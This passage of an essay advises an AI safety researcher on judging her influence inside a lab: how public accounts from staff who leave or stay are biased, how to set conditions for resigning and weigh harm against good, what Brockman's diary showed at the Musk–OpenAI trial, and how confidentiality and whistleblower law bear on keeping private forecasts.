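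She should also keep checking whether the words turn into decisions. Anthropic had circulated a draft federal AI bill, which leaked in early autumn and didn't cover everything the company wanted. Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the head of its federal affairs team, who explained that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. That is plausible, since the essay was only weeks old, and a forecast with a deadline in the summer of 2027 would test whether it was the real reason.

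### Who leaves, who stays and who speaks

Most of what outsiders know about influence inside labs comes from people who have resigned. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference, but that the company's opposition to a California safety bill was in some sense a betrayal of the plan they'd had in 2022. That plan was to test models for long-term dangers, win voluntary commitments from companies, and use both as a template for laws. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig announced in a newspaper article that she had resigned from OpenAI because of advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew, she feared that advertising revenue would give the company strong reasons to break its own rules on ads. The same week, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety staff, writing that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what matters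 most.

According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to. We can therefore learn a lot from his resignation about how dangerous he thinks the race is, but almost nothing about whether a safety researcher who stays for three years can change a lab.

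People who stay don't necessarily think the work is safer than those who leave do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate of the danger is also in double digits. Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree with the leavers about what to do, and may also disagree about how much an insider can change.

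Counting these accounts would not settle that disagreement, because people decide whether to leave, and whether to speak, partly based on how much influence they had. Suppose that of 100 safety-minded employees, 50 changed something important and 50 changed nothing. Five of the first group and 20 of the second leave. If three in five leavers speak publicly, we hear from 3 who had influence and 12 who didn't, so 80 per cent of the leavers' accounts are discouraging. Among those who stay, suppose one in five of those who had influence speak publicly, and one in ten of the others. That gives 9 accounts of influence and 3 of failure, so 75 per cent of the stayers' accounts are encouraging. Neither group's accounts show that half of the employees changed something important, even though everyone told the truth.

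Incentives may distort the accounts further. People who stay have a motive to believe that staying works. Kokotajlo warned colleagues who remained at OpenAI that the majority view and the staff's own incentives shape what counts as reasonable there, and that it was therefore no surprise that companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race. People who gave something up to leave have an equal motive to believe that staying was hopeless.

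The researcher can learn more from a small, complete sample than from many public accounts. She could list the last ten safety researchers to leave her part of the lab, including those who said nothing publicly, and ask each for one decision that went differently because of them. She could then ask ten who stayed the same question. Their answers will still be self-reports, but she will have chosen the people without knowing what they would say.

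### Writing down when to leave

A condition for leaving combines a forecast about the lab with a promise by the researcher. She might write, "If the lab releases a new version of its main model to any customer before we have run our test, I will resign within 30 days." She puts the chance of such a release in the next year at 0.15. She should also estimate the chance that she would keep her promise, say 0.7. To do that, she has to think about her bonus and her colleagues while she can still do so calmly.

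Nobody seems to have counted how many employees keep such promises, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. The people who kept more money than they thought fair later remembered being more generous than they were. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started thinking about leaving before the boardroom crisis of November 2023. He left five months after it and thinks he should have gone sooner. In Levitt's coin-toss study, people were happier six months later if the coin had led them to make an important change, which suggests that undecided people often wait too long.

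Anthropic's pledge to pause if a model crossed a certain line is a larger example of the same problem. The company changed the condition before it had to act on it. In Karnofsky's account, the severe consequences of pausing made it harder to judge honestly whether a model had crossed the line. The researcher faces the same pressure. If skipping the test means resigning, she has a strong reason to decide that running half of it still counts.

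She can reduce that pressure by asking the friend who holds copies of her forecasts to judge whether a condition has been met, if she is allowed to share enough for the friend to do so. She can also match the consequence to the breach. If the lab shortens the test once, she sends a written objection. If it does so three times in six months, she asks for a transfer or starts a job search. She keeps resignation for the one or two events that would show her reasons for joining were wrong. Karnofsky concluded from Anthropic's experience that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A promise to resign that she would never keep is likely to achieve less than a written objection she would send.

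Some conditions turn out to be badly chosen, so she needs a way to change them that she can't abuse. A 90-day waiting period would help. She writes down the new condition and her reasons, and it replaces the old one when the 90 days end. If the lab skips the test before then, the old promise still applies.

Money makes all this harder. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, despite the conflict of interest, and to keep thinking about whether to give them up. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. An employee can write the dates her shares vest beside her conditions for leaving. Then, if she keeps postponing the decision until just after the next date, she will know that the shares are the reason.

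### One baseline for harm and good

The last step in the influence-from-within claim is that the good changes outweigh what the work adds to the danger. To compare them, she has to measure both against the same alternative. She could easily rely on the replaceability claim to measure the harm against what a successor would do, but out of pride count the good as if a successor would have done none of it.

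Suppose that over two years, the researcher's work contributes 10 units of harm, by helping the lab release stronger models sooner, and 8 units of good, through safer decisions. These figures are invented, and she can only guess at the real ones. As in the earlier calculation, the next-best hire would start three months late and be 85 per cent as productive, so about 26 per cent of her output would not have happened without her.

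| What she assumes would happen without her | Harm she adds | Good she adds | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successor would do the harm, but nobody would do the good | 2.6 | 8.0 | +5.4 |
| A successor would do 85 per cent as much of both per month | 2.6 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| The post would stay empty | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| A successor would do 85 per cent as much harm per month, but half as much good | 2.6 | 4.5 | +1.9 |

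The first row mixes two baselines and gives by far the most flattering answer. With a single baseline, and no reason to think she differs from her successor more in one respect than in the other, she does slightly more harm than good. The last row also uses one baseline, but it assumes that the successor would be much worse at changing decisions than at engineering. That may be true, but if he would do more than about 78 per cent as much good per month as she does, her net effect is negative. The job's value therefore depends on how much good he would do, which she can partly check by keeping separate lists of what departing colleagues' successors do.

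She measured her own 0.15 against staying in the job and keeping quiet. If there is an even chance that the next-best candidate would have pushed for the launch rule as effectively as she did, her contribution compared with hiring him is about 0.075. She has to use the same baseline for her contribution and the 26 per cent.

Carlsmith gives a reason for caution about the fourth row. He writes that, to a first approximation, someone who joins an institution should expect to strengthen whatever it already does, good or harmful, though particular work can outweigh this. An employee who claims to be an exception should be able to name the decisions that went differently because of her.

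The same check applies to a whole company and its defenders. Karnofsky told Wiblin that if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly but the overall effect would be bad. He thinks most of Anthropic's rivals would race whatever it did. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an openly one-sided essay, argues that safety-minded staff sped up AI development considerably while giving flawed safety reasons for it. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed the company's chip team and its spending on automating research, among other things. Amodei answered with a list of costly safety choices, including aggressive bioweapons filters and a delayed model. Neither list shows what rivals would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

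If rivals would have built equally powerful models anyway, they might also have built some of the same safeguards. Anthropic claims that its example led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt safety frameworks within months. If its policies can influence its rivals that quickly, its new models probably can too. An employee who takes a share of the credit for the frameworks should therefore take the same share of the blame for speeding up the race.

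## Confidentiality, and journals that end up in court

The researcher writes for herself and one friend, but even a journal meant for no other reader can end up in court. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, wrote his for himself alone, and in May 2026 a lawyer questioned him about it in front of a jury. It is the best-documented private journal from inside an AI lab.

### Exhibit 161

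Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 and types it on his laptop, according to Mint's *The secret diary that Has spilled into the Musk vs. OpenAI feud*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with him and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Brockman and Sam Altman of taking his money for a nonprofit and then turning the nonprofit into a business. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of the journal through discovery, the process that lets each side in a US lawsuit demand relevant documents from the other. In January 2026, the public learned that the journal existed.

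That month Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the fraud claim and three others against OpenAI to trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes two documents she cited. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, emailed Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote privately that he didn't want to say they were committed to it, adding "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp seeks profit while pursuing a stated public purpose.) The judge wrote that his entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*.

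On 4 May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Brockman about another 2017 entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman had just testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Atkins (2026) reports in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that Brockman wrote the entry days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The court also saw entries from August and September 2017, in which he weighed money against OpenAI's mission and wrote about his difficulties with Musk. The November entry, which he wrote before and after an important meeting with Musk, became Exhibit 161.

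*Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He said he wrote in the journal to think through decisions and when very important things happened. When OpenAI's lawyer asked who he had written it for, he replied, "Myself." He said it was very painful to have everyone reading it, but that it contained nothing he was ashamed of.

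On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so they never decided whether the journal showed a plan to deceive. Musk said he would appeal.

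OpenAI won, but a New York judge had already ordered it in March to give portions of the journal to newspapers and authors who are suing the company over copyright, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Their case is unrelated to Musk's, but the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that the journal came to light through his.

### What the longer extracts changed

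In January OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's journal and printed longer passages in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk's court filing had quoted the words "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". Brockman goes on to write that they also want to get back to work, and that it isn't clear how they would get there. OpenAI says the line about a lie concerned Musk's demand that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time. On OpenAI's account, Brockman was explaining why he shouldn't make a promise he might break, and he never made it.

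That reading fits the sentence, which begins with "if". The Next Web dropped the condition and reported that Brockman had called his public commitment to the nonprofit "a lie". But the longer extracts contain lines that hurt OpenAI, such as "the true answer is that we want him out". Brockman also predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI's extract has a gap in the middle, so readers still can't judge the whole entry.

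The notes from 2017 are awkward for Musk too. In a call that September, he talked about turning OpenAI into a "B-corp or C-corp or something", which fits poorly with his later complaint that the founders had betrayed a promise to remain a nonprofit. The notes are useful because their writer didn't know that OpenAI would become one of the most valuable companies in the world, or that by 2026 both sides would have billions of dollars at stake in what they remembered.

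### Writing for a reader

A writer who expects other people to read her notes may stop being candid. Brockman testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023. He didn't say why, and Musk didn't sue until the following year, so the lawsuit may have had nothing to do with it. But if the researcher thinks her lab's lawyers might read her entry on joining, she may leave the salary off her list of reasons, or change her estimate of the danger to one that would look better in a newspaper. The record would then no longer show what she thought when she joined.

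Marking a page as private doesn't keep it out of court. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud, wrote "CONFIDENTIAL" at the top of a list of his own ideas, and prosecutors obtained it anyway. After Brockman's journal came out, the hosts of a technology podcast wondered why any executive would keep one. Nobody can demand a journal that doesn't exist, but Musk's lawyers also had emails, texts and meeting notes, which lab employees produce every day. An employee who keeps no journal has only the records she wrote for other people.

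She can reduce the problem by keeping two records, one for her motives, doubts and complaints about colleagues, and one for forecasts with their dates, probabilities and outcomes. Most of the lines that hurt Brockman were about what he wanted and how he felt, and a forecast needs neither. If he had written only "OpenAI will have a for-profit arm by the end of 2019 (0.7)" in November 2017, his notes would not have included the line about a billion dollars. He would still have had a good forecast to score, since OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019.

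The 0.7 would also have been useful to Musk's lawyers if they could have set it beside an assurance that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. A dull record gives opponents less to quote, but it can still show that someone said one thing and expected another. The split also has a drawback for the researcher, because her reasons for joining belong in the candid record, which she is more likely to stop keeping.

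### Contracts, secrets and laptops

For most employees, a confidentiality agreement is a more immediate limit than a lawsuit. Labs commonly ask staff to sign one. The terms vary, but they typically cover any non-public information learned at work and still apply after the employee leaves. Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish, but few people do. The researcher's forecast about the launch rule includes the lines "Nobody has put a proposal to the launch committee" and "My team lead favours one". Both are non-public facts about how the lab makes decisions, though neither looks like a secret, and she could breach such an agreement by keeping the forecast at home.

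The law protects trade secrets even without a contract. Roughly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A limit on a test score or a plan for dividing up chips might qualify. The legal danger is greatest when someone moves to a rival. Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it stole secrets about data centres by hiring xAI's staff. A judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI has appealed. If a departing employee takes a detailed journal with her, it could supply the evidence missing from a case like this.

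She also has to decide where to keep the record. Her employer can usually read what is on a work laptop, and she will lose access to it the day she leaves. Copying the same notes to her own phone may break the lab's rules. A chatbot is no more private. In the copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed, and later another 88 million. Typing a lab's plans into an outside company's model may also count as disclosing them.

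Someone who keeps a journal can't count on being able to destroy it if a lawsuit comes. Under US law, people and companies who expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve documents relevant to it, and a company's lawyers will often send staff a notice telling them what to keep. Courts can penalise someone who deletes notes once that duty applies, even if the notes were harmless. Giving an existing journal to a lawyer generally doesn't make it privileged, meaning protected from disclosure.

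### What whistleblower law protects

Confidentiality has exceptions for people who report certain dangers or breaches of the law. The most relevant for staff at American labs is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if, for example, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

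The researcher tests models for dangerous abilities, so she would probably be covered, but an engineer who makes the same models faster probably wouldn't be. SB 53 also limits who can receive the report. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the friend who holds copies of her forecasts.

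Large developers must also follow the safety framework they publish. If her launch rule became part of that framework and the lab then released a model without running the test, she could report a breach of the law. If the rule existed only on the lab's internal site, she would have to show that skipping the test created a catastrophic danger, which is much harder.

If she sued the company for punishing her and showed that her report had contributed to the punishment, SB 53 would require the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Her dated notes of when she raised the concern, and of what her manager said about her work before and after she raised it, may be her best evidence.

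Federal protection is patchier. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors and former staff as well as current employees, and protect reports to Congress. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

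The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws to their employer or to the authorities. If they go public, it protects them only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that Act.

These laws protect particular reports to particular people, and none gives an employee a general right to take company information home for her own records. The details change over time and vary by country and contract, so someone thinking of reporting a danger needs a lawyer who represents her and not the company.

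### Records without secrets

The researcher can still keep a useful record at home, though she will learn less from it. For example, she can forecast only what will become public. Instead of "The lab's launch procedure will require our test", she can write "The lab's published safety framework will require a test for biological weapons before launch". Anyone can check that, even after she has left.

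But the lab might adopt the rule and never publish it. If the chance that it would publish an adopted rule is 0.7, her two probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45 become 0.42 and about 0.32, and her expected contribution falls from 0.15 to about 0.11. If the forecast fails, she won't be able to tell from her home record whether the committee rejected her rule or the communications staff left it out.

She could instead forecast what she will say later, such as "On 30 November 2027 I will say that the change I joined to make has happened (0.60)". This reveals no confidential details, but she has to remember which change she meant and what would have counted as making it. If the committee has adopted a weaker rule by then, she may sincerely remember wanting that one.

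Another way is to keep only the numbers at home and describe the events in a document on the lab's system, if the lab permits it. The entry on her own computer might read "No. 4, last quarter of 2027, 0.60 if I push, 0.45 if I don't", with a 1 or a 0 added later to record whether the event happened. She rounds the deadline to the quarter because an exact date could reveal a launch.

From the numbers alone, she could calculate her score of 0.229 on the ten invented forecasts and see that she had been too hopeful, but not that most of her failures involved the same committee. Adding a letter for each kind of decision would recover some of the lost information, but would also reveal slightly more. Once she leaves the lab, she loses the key and can no longer check whether she marked No. 4 fairly.

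The friend can work from the same list. He sees only the probabilities and results, not the events, so he can still count the entries and remind her of reviews but can no longer settle doubtful cases. A colleague at the lab who already knows about the decision could settle them, but he has the same managers and may have wanted the same outcome.

If the friend also holds hashes of the full entries, as a check that she hasn't altered them, she should be careful with short entries. Someone who guessed the wording of an entry could quickly hash it with every whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 versions matched. She can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the entry before hashing it, and storing the string with the original entry at the lab. If she leaves without them, the friend's hash will no longer prove anything.
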